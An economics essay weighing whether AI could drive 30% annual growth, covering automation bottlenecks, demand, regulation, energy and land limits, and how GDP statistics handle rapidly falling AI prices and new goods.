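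A third reason is the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's first simulation starts from the historical rate, at which machines need about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. In *GATE*, the pace depends on an implausibly large investment in computing power. An elasticity of 0.6 is within the range of published estimates, and people would surely change jobs to some extent, so *GATE*'s projection of how much output could eventually rise is more convincing than its projection of how soon.

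### Whether the last human tasks could go together

The pace of automation matters even more than the elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly

people's own improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)

For the economy to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.3, or about 10% if it is 0.6. There would also have to be enough investment for capital to keep up. The historical rate of automation is 1.7% a year, and the rate in computer manufacturing was about 4%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also identifies the speed of automation as the crux when it compares Jones and Tonetti with Davidson and colleagues, in whose model fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks.

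Jones and Tonetti's model may be too pessimistic in how it treats innovation. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, so nobody can choose to work on the tasks that hold back growth. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that firms would have intense incentives to work on those tasks. The Baumol effect strengthens these incentives, because automating a task becomes more profitable as the world spends more of its income on it. Coey also points out that AI might help people with the tasks they keep, whereas the model assigns each task entirely to people or to machines. The model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so AI cannot improve itself faster than technology in general improves. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

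The fixed list of tasks is another simplification. It includes only things that people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and treats new technologies as new ways of doing them. This leaves out tasks like repairing computers, which nobody did in 1900. Including new tasks could make predicted growth slower or faster. New essential tasks that only people can do would create new weak links, but an economy can also remove a weak link by changing what it makes. For example, a builder who cannot find a robot to rewire old houses might put up new ones that robots can wire. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new goods and report that many of its predictions were the same.

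A more radical objection is that general-purpose AI could learn any job, and so would take over all the remaining human tasks at once. Earlier automation was gradual and left the hardest tasks for last because most machines did only one thing. The blog Bayesian Investor made this case in July 2026. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and that annual growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks will stop mattering once no task that limits output depends on humans.

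This is logically correct, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines can do everything. It also matters whether the last tasks are automated at the same time, because nearly all of the gain comes at the end. With σ at 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, infinite productivity in 90% of the economy raises output 2.7-fold. The increase is 7-fold at 99% and 19-fold at 99.9%. If the last tenth of tasks took 50 years to automate, most of the benefit would take 50 years to arrive.

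The evidence that the last tasks will be automated at about the same time is much better for cognitive work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on benchmarks of cognitive tasks and asserts that the pattern extends to robots. Self-driving cars are a reason to be more cautious. Charles Jones notes that driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, yet more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. This example is not decisive, because those cars were built for a single task and could not draw on today's general-purpose AI. But automating physical work also requires manufacturing robots, not just copying software.

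Some tasks might stay human even if robots could do them. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably go on running kindergartens, comforting patients with dementia and playing professional sport for decades. Bayesian Investor thinks that AI will be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the rest do not matter for expanding industry. That may be true of industry, but GDP also includes kindergartens and football matches. If parents and fans still want people to do this work, spending will shift towards it as everything else gets cheaper. Factory output could then grow by 30% a year while GDP grew much more slowly.

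## Physical limits, adoption and demand

Slow adoption, regulation and cautious investors could keep growth from ever reaching 30% a year. Shortages of energy, land and minerals would mostly end such growth after it had begun rather than prevent it, because the economy could become many times larger before it ran out of them.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that AI will bring double-digit growth to advanced economies within 10 to 15 years only if five assumptions all hold:

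1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

They expect growth closer to 4–5%. Moll has also bet $40,000 against 15% growth in American output per person by 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Growth of 30% for the whole world would be much harder to reach, so any failure of these assumptions would matter even more.

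Fast automation is doubtful because many tasks have no clear test of success. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* cites diagnosing a cough, hiring the right candidate and teaching a class of teenagers. It also reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI can affect only about 5% of output. One reply is that automation need not be complete, since growth can pass 20% in Potlogea and Ho's simulations when AI does 30% of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that automation can't be very slow. The highest estimate they consider plausible is that full automation takes ten billion times as much training computation as AI needs to have a noticeable economic effect. Better chips, better software and more spending would close even that gap in 30 to 40 years. A 10,000-fold rise in output would mean average growth of 12% a year if it took 80 years, and 30%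 if it took 35.

But computation is a poor guide to how fast robots will learn physical work. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil later expected American growth to take 30 years or more to pass 5%, partly because AI struggled with routine physical tasks.

Spending may also move away from whatever AI makes cheap. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts a growing "relational sector", where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much this could hold back growth. Suppose people want humans to do a fraction f of today's work, machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else, and all workers move into the human part. With an elasticity of substitution σ, output rises by a factor of

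(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives this factor, and the number of years for which it would allow 30% growth.

| Work reserved for humans | Rise in output, σ = 0.33 | Years at 30% | Rise in output, σ = 0.71 | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 17 | 36,000-fold | 40 |
| 10% | 32-fold | 13 | 3,200-fold | 31 |
| 25% | 8-fold | 8 | 128-fold | 18 |

Erdil and Besiroglu think 5 to 10% and an elasticity of about 0.7 are realistic, so they consider this objection very unlikely to block explosive growth. Both numbers are guesses about how people would behave in a much richer world. But even the least favourable row allows eight years of 30% growth, if automating the other three-quarters of the work takes no longer than that. If the automation took 20 years, growth would average 11%.

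Demand might also fail to keep up with output. With a constant population, 15 years of 30% growth would raise American output per person from about $90,000 a year to $4.6 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) points out that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to consume. It argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse, as with China's ghost cities.

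The best reply is that everything an economy produces is also someone's income, so there is always enough money to buy it. Most people are also far from the limit of what they could use. Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply its output many times. If the owners of machines save most of their income, they can pay for the investment that rapid growth requires.

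Investors will commit money only if they expect customers later, and they have little evidence about future demand. Wachter and Wachter, one an economist at the Wharton School and the other at the hedge fund Point72, built scenarios to match the AI industry's own forecasts. These imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra growth in total by 2030. Even 58 points over four years is only about 12% a year. Investors' hesitation seems a more serious obstacle to growth than consumers running out of things they want to buy.

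Cyberattacks would have to be very destructive and repeated to prevent explosive growth through direct damage alone. An attack that permanently destroyed 5% of output would set back an economy growing at 30% a year by little more than two months. AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Attacks might slow growth more by making firms distrust AI and keep people in charge of work it could do.

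Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the same problem as one of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. They find it quite plausible that alignment problems would block explosive growth if people had to keep 25% of tasks and σ were about a third. Yet elsewhere they use the same numbers, shown in the bottom row of the table, to argue that a preference for human workers would not block it. Both conclusions can hold only if alignment problems also slow the automation of the other tasks.

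Of the assumptions behind explosive growth, only automated research is clearly unnecessary. In a model by Erdil and Besiroglu with no technological progress, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 30% a year if an AI worker costs $15,000 or less. If it invests half, the AI worker can cost up to $56,000. They estimate that an AI worker would have cost about $15,000 in 2023, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At the high end of estimates of the brain's computing power, the cost would be $150,000. These figures exclude the cost of robots.

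A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 70%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that such conditions are correlated, because AI good enough to remove one bottleneck will probably be good at removing others. That seems right for automation and research, but less so for investors' caution or people's preference for human company.

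### Electrification and the billion little bottlenecks

Electricity shows how long a very useful technology can take to affect growth. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Many factories then replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the work, which often required a new building. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds only one break in the trend of American total factor productivity in 130 years, in about 1930, nearly half a century after Edison's station opened.

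A similar delay would greatly reduce AI's effect on annual growth. If automation raised output a hundredfold over about 18 years, growth would average 30% a year, but over 50 years it would average less than 10%.

Whether AI will spread faster was a main disagreement in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu that *Asterisk* magazine published in June 2023. They asked what would happen once AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu put a 65% chance on growth at least ten times the rate of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance at 10 to 20%.

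Besiroglu argued that earlier machines automated small parts of production and also required expensive changes everywhere else. AI that can do whatever a person does could take over many existing jobs with far less reorganisation. Clancy instead expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. A robot may learn some trades as slowly as an apprentice, because the work generates data no faster. Rival companies might also use much of their new AI capacity to compete with each other through advertising or patent disputes.

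Besiroglu replied that researchers with far more resources could run experiments side by side, such as launching a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. They could also replace some tests with simulations. Running experiments in parallel would help most when researchers already know what they want to try and don't need the result of one experiment to design the next.

Clancy's main point still holds despite this reply. Different industries can have different bottlenecks, so no single one has to affect the whole economy. The products of industries that avoid bottlenecks will become cheap, and those industries will shrink as a share of GDP, as with other weak links. Clancy also found many of Besiroglu's answers speculative, and noted that some assumed AI was already powerful enough to change politics.

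Neither persuaded the other in their 2023 debate. Besiroglu ended by recommending a probability of 25 to 75% for explosive growth, and Clancy still expected faster growth but not an explosion. Clancy writes in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) that people are still repeating the same arguments. The article argues that this is because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people reasonably keep the views they started with.

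### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of certain professions, or limit the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, since AI promises both wealth and military advantage. They also cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had lifted the bans by the 1840s.

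Limits on training would also get harder to enforce. In a debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years.

These are good reasons to doubt that governments could keep AI from spreading, but weaker reasons to expect rapid use, because ordinary rules can delay use even when nobody is trying to stop AI. Builders need planning permission, doctors need licences and new medicines need trials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. American regulators held a key meeting on it almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice.

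Slow regulation could keep world growth low for long only if it were nearly universal. If countries producing a tenth of world output grew by 50% a year and all the others by 3%, the world economy would grow by less than 8% in the first year. After about seven years it would be growing by more than 30% a year, because the fast-growing countries would by then produce most of world output.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, lists the three strongest objections as regulation, the possibility that automation will take a century or more, and the difficulty of alignment. The full review rates all three "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four others "very unlikely" to do so: disappointing research, a preference for human work, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth this century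 about as likely as not, given AI that could do most or all human work.

### How fast factories could reproduce

An automated economy can grow only as fast as its machines can build more machines. To grow 30% a year, it would have to double every 2.6 years. Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year for American industry, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate about the same for robots, which leaves some margin.

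Construction times could use up that margin. Suppose that an economy would double every year if new equipment worked as soon as someone paid for it, but that the equipment actually takes T years to build and install. The continuous growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(g × T) = 0.69

where 0.69 is the continuous rate that doubles output in a year.

| Time to build | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
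| 1 year | 56% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 16% |

So an average delay of about four years would keep even this economy from growing explosively. The table assumes that investors pay the full cost at the start. If they spread payments evenly over construction, a four-year project has roughly the effect of a two-year delay.

Some essential projects take much longer to build than a robot. The IMF lists energy supply, electricity grids and data-centre infrastructure among the possible limits on productivity gains in the near term, however fast AI improves. Rapid growth also makes long projects riskier, because investors have to pay for more capacity before the customers for it exist. If power stations take four years to build, a country growing at 3% a year needs new capacity under construction equal to 13% of what it already has, while one growing at 30% needs 186%.

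Erdil and Besiroglu think such delays are manageable. China's economy has grown by about 15% in single years, so 30% growth would be only twice its best rate, and AI would help to plan and build. But China could import machines and fuel, while a world economy growing at 30% would have to produce all of its own.

Digital workers face fewer delays but would also start from a small base. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. If that number doubled every year, it would take just over five years to match the 3.6 billion human workers.

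### Energy, heat, land and minerals

If growth did reach 30%, it would run into physical limits surprisingly soon. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times as much. If energy use rose in step with output, the time needed to reach that level would be

ln(8,700) / ln(1.3) = 35 years

At 3% growth, reaching the physical limit would take about 300 years. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures leave room for a thousandfold increase, which shortens the time at 30% growth only to 26 years. At 30% growth, a tenfold error in any physical limit changes the date by less than nine years.

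Other limits would come sooner. About half of the sunlight reaches the ground, and less than a third of the Earth's surface is land. If solar panels covered all the land and converted a fifth of the light that reached them, they would supply some 5,000 terawatts.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so power stations that don't run on sunlight also add heat to the planet. Releasing about 1,900 terawatts of heat would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, eventually by around 3°C. Solar panels largely avoid this, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

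Land use has less room to grow than energy use. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

| Limit, if use rises in step with output | Room to grow | Years at 30% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on all habitable land | 67-fold | 16 | 142 |
| Waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 94-fold | 17 | 154 |
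| Solar panels on all land | 250-fold | 21 | 187 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,700-fold | 35 | 307 |

Minerals are harder to assess. A deposit that would last 100 years at today's rate of use would last less than 13 years if use grew by 30% a year, and a 1,000-year deposit would last 21 years. Recycling would help very little. If products lasted ten years, scrap could supply only about 7% of the metal needed, because the economy would have been much smaller when it made them.

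Besiroglu argues that a scarce material limits growth only if the economy can't do without it, even advanced technology can't replace it, and enormous effort can't raise its supply tenfold. Clancy suggested rare earth metals as a possible case, but neither could show whether they meet these conditions. The test is reasonable for judging whether growth could reach 30%, but too lenient for judging how long such growth could last, because the economy would need another tenfold increase in everything it uses every nine years.

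### How long a burst could last

Output can grow faster than energy use. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one, and better software can do more on the same chips. World output per unit of energy has improved by 1 to 2% a year in recent decades. If it kept improving at 1.5%, energy use under 30% annual growth would match all incoming sunlight after 37 years, compared with 35 years if efficiency didn't improve. If efficiency gains also sped up tenfold, to 15% a year, it would take 74 years.

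Computing could become much more energy-efficient. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts and the brain about 20, though by one estimate they perform a similar number of operations per second. Closing that gap would let the number of digital workers grow by 30% a year for 13 or 14 years without using more electricity. Transport, heating and smelting offer smaller savings, because physics sets a minimum energy requirement for many of these processes. Once energy use stopped growing, output could grow only as fast as the value produced per unit of energy. That growth could continue for a long time, but probably not at 30% a year if people still wanted more houses and travel as well as better software.

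In principle, the economy could also expand into space. Ho (2026) argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people should think harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors around the sun. Even capturing all the sun's energy would allow only about 82 more years of 30% growth in energy use.

Unforeseen limits could end a burst earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu make a rough estimate of this risk from history. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold from the farming era until slow population growth stopped the acceleration. If one new bottleneck appears per thirtyfold acceleration, there is a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up another tenfold. They give this estimate less weight than their examination of particular resources, which is sensible because it rests on a single case.

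No known physical limit rules out a decade of 30% growth. Output would be 14 times as large, and even without any gain in efficiency, energy use would be about 280 terawatts, less than 0.2% of incoming sunlight. After two decades at the same efficiency, output would be 190 times as large and energy use would be 3,800 terawatts, twice the level at which waste heat becomes a serious problem. A third decade would require 52,000 terawatts, ten times what solar panels on all the world's land could supply, unless the economy produced far more from each unit of energy.

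## What GDP measures when technology makes goods cheap

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of everything an economy produces, weighted by how much people spend on each product. Technology that makes a product cheap and plentiful therefore raises growth a lot while people spend much of their money on that product, but hardly at all once they spend little on it. So an economy could change very fast without recording 30% annual growth. It could also, at least in principle, record such growth without making people much better off.

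### Prices, quantities and real GDP

Suppose a country produces only translations and haircuts, and a new computer program makes translation much cheaper.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 100 at $10 | 400 at $1 |
| Haircuts | 100 at $10 | 100 at $10 |
| Nominal GDP | $2,000 | $1,400 |

Nominal GDP, the value of output at current prices, falls by 30%. Yet the country has as many haircuts as before and four times as many translations. People sometimes conclude from examples like this that AI could shrink the economy by making its products nearly free. It could shrink nominal GDP, but real GDP leaves out the change in prices. Statisticians calculate its growth in three steps:

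1. They value both years' output at year 1 prices. It rises from $2,000 to $5,000, or 2.5-fold.
2. They value both years' output at year 2 prices. It rises from $1,100 to $1,400, or 1.27-fold.
3. They multiply the two results and take the square root, which gives 1.78. Real GDP has grown by 78%.

Growth looks faster at year 1 prices because all 400 translations count as $10 each, although people bought the extra 300 only after the price fell. At year 2 prices, every translation counts as $1, although the first 100 were worth at least $10 each to their buyers. The Fisher index is a compromise that averages the two measures.

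A price index measures the average change in prices. Nominal GDP fell to 0.70 times its old level while real GDP rose to 1.78 times its old level, so average prices fell to 0.70/1.78, or 0.39, times their old level. In practice, a central bank would probably try to prevent this 61% drop. If its policy made every year 2 price 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, a haircut would cost $25 and nominal GDP would rise to $3,500, but real GDP would still have grown by 78%.

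### Chain-weighting and a tenfold improvement

To measure growth over a longer period, statisticians repeat these steps for each pair of neighbouring years or quarters and multiply the results, a method called chain-weighting. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted it in 1996. Before that, the bureau valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, and computer prices were falling so quickly that the growth figures depended heavily on which year it chose.

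When the steps are very short, the calculation reduces to a simple formula, which Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out for consumption:

real growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

Here g₁ is the growth rate of the quantity of good 1, and s₁ is good 1's share of spending. For example, if a tenth of all spending goes on bread, 5% more bread raises real consumption by 0.5%.

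Suppose one sector's output rises tenfold every year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. The table assumes the sector's share of spending stays constant during the year, so its prices must fall about as fast as its output rises.

| Fast sector's share of spending | Real GDP growth, weights updated continuously | Real GDP growth, comparing whole years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 14% | 25% |
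| 11% | 31% | 51% |

Technical progress is the same in every row, but growth would fall from 14% to 3% if the sector's share fell from 5% to 0.5%. This is how Baumol's cost disease lowers measured growth.

The last column shows a more practical problem, which is that measured growth can depend on how often statisticians update the weights. The frequency makes almost no difference at ordinary growth rates, but a tenfold change is too large to measure accurately in a single annual step. With quarterly steps, the economy in the middle row would grow by 15%, close to the continuous figure. An economy could therefore exceed 30% growth in annual calculations but stay far below it in quarterly ones.

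Chain-weighting still works much better than the alternatives. Suppose the fast sector keeps its 5% share and its tenfold growth for three years. Chained real GDP rises by 49%. Measured at first-year prices, real GDP would rise 51-fold, almost entirely because of products that had become a thousand times more plentiful. Measured at last-year prices, it would rise by only 12%. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Output valued at the old price of orange juice would rise enormously, even though people would mostly have gained only free orange juice.

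### When the product itself changes

Prices are easy to compare only if the product stays the same. The simplest method, a matched-model index, follows the price of each model from month to month and leaves out a new model until its second month on sale. If a new computer is twice as good as the old one and costs the same, the index does not change.

A hedonic index instead estimates how prices depend on characteristics such as speed and memory, and then how much the price of a fixed set of characteristics has changed. Conversable Economist notes that the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Buyers were getting much better computers, not spending three-quarters less on each one.

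Conventional price indexes can miss very large improvements. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) compared a conventional price index for lighting with the price of light itself. Lighting can be compared over long periods because people want the same illumination from a candle as from a bulb, whereas nobody made most of the things people buy today in 1800. He estimated how efficiently each technology produced light and traced the price back to Babylonian times. He found that the conventional index had understated the growth of output since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

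This is probably because an ordinary index follows the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity, so it records no saving when a household switches from one to another and gets far more light for its money. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026) avoids price indexes by presenting Nordhaus's data as the working time needed for a fixed amount of light, roughly what an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour.

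Spread over 190 years, an error of that size comes to 3.6 to 4% a year. This is as large as the world economy's growth rate in a good year, but it applies to only one service. If lighting took 1% of spending, correcting the error would add about 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. Nordhaus suspected that wages and total output had grown much faster than the official figures show. Such an understatement is not plausible for haircuts, but it is for transport and medicine, where people also switched to entirely new products.

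The lighting example gives us reason to expect official statistics to miss some of what AI brings. It is weaker evidence that explosive growth would go unmeasured, because the past growth figures of 3% a year also left out many improvements. A fair comparison would have to correct both the old and new figures.

### Thirteen-fold or 40% a year

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ enormously, mainly because they hold quality constant in different ways. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

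*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind these figures, finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the prices of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did. The price falls fastest when a level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach that level can briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range, a five- to tenfold fall each year.

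Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built the kind of index that a statistical agency might use. It combines list prices of AI models for text and code with a capability scale based on thousands of benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model index of the price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by 7% a year, while a hedonic index, which adjusts for capability, fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%.

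The average list price rose during this period, so the entire decline in the hedonic index came from better models. Half of that decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in those months, so a matched-model index could not record the improvement. The American consumer price index uses matched models for software.

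Even a 40% fall is much smaller than a 13-fold fall, which is 92%. The two estimates measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at a given level of performance, as if buyers always switched to it at once. Zhu averages over all models on sale, including expensive ones, and weights them equally, however few people use them. For the 56 models with usage data in 2025, the hedonic price fell by 86% a year unweighted and 95% when weighted by use. Those models may not be typical, but this suggests that equal weights hide much of the fall in what buyers pay.

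Neither figure reliably measures what it costs to get work done. Companies may be selling AI below cost, in which case their investors are subsidizing part of the fall in price. A better model may also use more tokens on each task. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, though the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered few of the models at the cost frontier.

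The estimated fall in prices also depends on how capability is measured. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated annual price fall from 40% to 29%, or from 59% to 32% under another way of treating errors in the scores. A price index requires measuring how much better one model is than another, which is much harder than ranking them.

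### The AI economy as an island

How AI services enter GDP depends on who buys them. A household's subscription counts as consumption, and computing power that a company buys for research counts as investment. When a law firm buys AI to help write contracts, the service is an intermediate input, like the flour in bread, and contributes to GDP only through the contracts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls it reasonable to assume that a large share of AI services currently goes directly to final users and so appears quickly in GDP.

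Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, stress the opposite problem, that most AI output counts as an intermediate input and so doesn't appear separately in GDP. They propose a separate measure, AI GDP, which treats all American AI computing as if it took place on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. Training a new model counts as investment.

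Korinek and McKelvey estimated how much electricity AI data centres used, worked out how many hours of chip time it could power, and multiplied those hours by rental prices. This gave a total of $219 billion for computing in 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that computing goes into training, so they assumed an even split between training and inference (running finished models). They also assumed that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the inference.

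| Part of AI GDP | 2025, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −11.9 |
| Less labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

AI GDP grew by 145% in 2025 before adjusting for quality. Korinek and McKelvey adjusted for quality by using the lowest price on offer at each level of capability and allowing for models' increasingly long answers. By this measure, the price of inference falls 16-fold a year, and real AI GDP grew by about 2,650% in 2025. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a shorter version for policymakers, identifies better algorithms as the largest source of growth in AI production, ahead of better chips and more data centres.

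The choice of price index accounts for most of this. Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold in 2025 by their estimate. Dividing it by the various price indexes gives very different rates of real growth. (The indexes cover slightly different periods and products, so this is only a rough comparison.)

| Price index for AI | Yearly change in price | Growth of inference output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 142% |
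| Zhu, matched models | −7% | 160% |
| Zhu, hedonic | −40% | 300% |
| Roodman and Bye | −92% | 3,050% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | 3,750% |

Even the lowest rate is far above 30%, so the AI sector is almost certainly growing explosively. But quality-adjusted output is a poor guide to how much the sector matters. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would be about $31 trillion, slightly more than the whole American economy. This figure is distorted in the same way as in the orange juice example, since people bought so much AI in 2025 only because it had become cheap. An answer that scores twice as high on a benchmark also may not be worth twice as much. Conversable Economist similarly argues that extra speed and power may add little once users have what they need.

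Chain-weighting gives a more sensible answer. AI GDP was only about 0.8% of American GDP in 2025, and Korinek and McKelvey calculate that American growth that year would have been at most 4 percentage points higher if all the improvement in AI had passed into final goods. Even the 4-point figure seems to depend on comparing whole years. With continuously updated weights, the gain is 1.8 points, which is AI's average share of about 0.55% multiplied by the natural logarithm of a 28-fold increase.

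Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that AI noticeably distorts today's headline figures, but they expect this to change if AI starts to replace workers on a large scale. Computers remained a small part of the economy as they got cheaper, partly because they needed people to use them. If AI could do whole jobs, its price might depend on the wages it saves instead of the price of last year's model, and might then stop falling so fast. AI's share of spending could then rise while its output kept growing, so the formula for real growth would multiply a large s by a large g.

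Statistical agencies might record such a change late or in the wrong place. According to Brookings, an American research institute, agencies often value the AI systems a company builds for itself by what they cost to build. If a system becomes twice as useful at the same cost, its recorded output doesn't change. Any extra output from the company that uses it looks like growth in total factor productivity.

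### Free services and work done at home

GDP mostly counts things that people pay for. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% were paying for it. The accounts record no household consumption for the others, however much they value the service. (AI GDP partly avoids this problem, because it counts the computing whether or not anyone pays for the answers.)

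GDP also leaves out work that people do for themselves. A restaurant meal adds more to GDP than the same meal cooked at home, because GDP counts the restaurant's cooking but only the home cook's ingredients. A household robot would therefore add to GDP when someone bought it, but not when it cooked dinner or folded the laundry. If many families stopped going to restaurants because their robots cooked better, restaurants' contribution to GDP would shrink.

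AI can lower recorded output even in ordinary services. If a free chatbot correctly tells a patient that a doctor's visit is unnecessary, the patient saves time and money, but GDP includes one fewer consultation. Coyle and Poquiz call this "output-saving technical change", a term they take from Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura. Governments often value public services at cost, so a school or welfare office that uses AI to do the same work with fewer staff may also appear to produce less.

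Because of these effects, GDP could miss a good deal of progress, but it could miss sustained explosive growth only if free or home-made services kept replacing paid ones. Patients who save money on consultations will usually spend it on something else, and the doctors can treat other people. Coyle and Poquiz accept that total output may eventually rise as a result, and expect output and welfare to diverge mainly in the short run.

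### New goods and prosperity

Better data could in principle solve the measurement problems posed by free services and quality changes. Trammell argues that real GDP also has a deeper flaw that no data could fix. It measures prosperity perfectly only if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, just more of each. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Real people's tastes are not homothetic, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on food than someone who is starving.

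In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But real GDP growth is now an average of the two rates, weighted by spending. When half of spending goes to music, growth is 3%. As food becomes more plentiful and music's share of spending approaches 100%, growth falls towards 1%.

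Real GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its current output as well as on the output itself. Suppose food production grows by 5% a year for 20 years. Without music, real GDP rises 2.65-fold. If music takes half of all spending throughout, real GDP rises only 1.8-fold. If the musicians then stop playing, real GDP falls below that level. The economy now produces exactly as much food as it would have without any musicians, but its real GDP is lower.

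Inventing more goods could slow measured growth more generally. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could improve a single good by 5% a year. If they divide their time evenly among n goods, each good improves by 5/n % a year. The added variety makes people better off even though it slows growth. Trammell adds that new goods may improve slowly at first because producers have little experience making them.

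Trammell's most extreme model has an endless series of goods, each with its own singularity. At time t, one worker can produce 1/(n − t) units of good n. Production per worker grows without limit as t approaches n, and from time n on the good is free. People can get only limited satisfaction from any one good. At each moment they take all they want of the free goods and spend their money on those that will become free within the next unit of time.

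If i is the time until a good becomes free, then with the satisfaction function that Trammell chose, the good's share of spending is proportional to 4i × (−ln i), and its quantity grows at a rate of 1/(i × (−ln i)). Multiplying the two gives 4, whatever i is. Real GDP growth is therefore constant at 400% per unit of time, even though production of every good eventually becomes infinite. That growth is explosive if the unit is a year, but a familiar 4% a year if the unit is a century.

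Trammell uses books as an analogy. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so copies of old books have already had a singularity. This has had no visible effect on GDP because readers now spend their money on new books.

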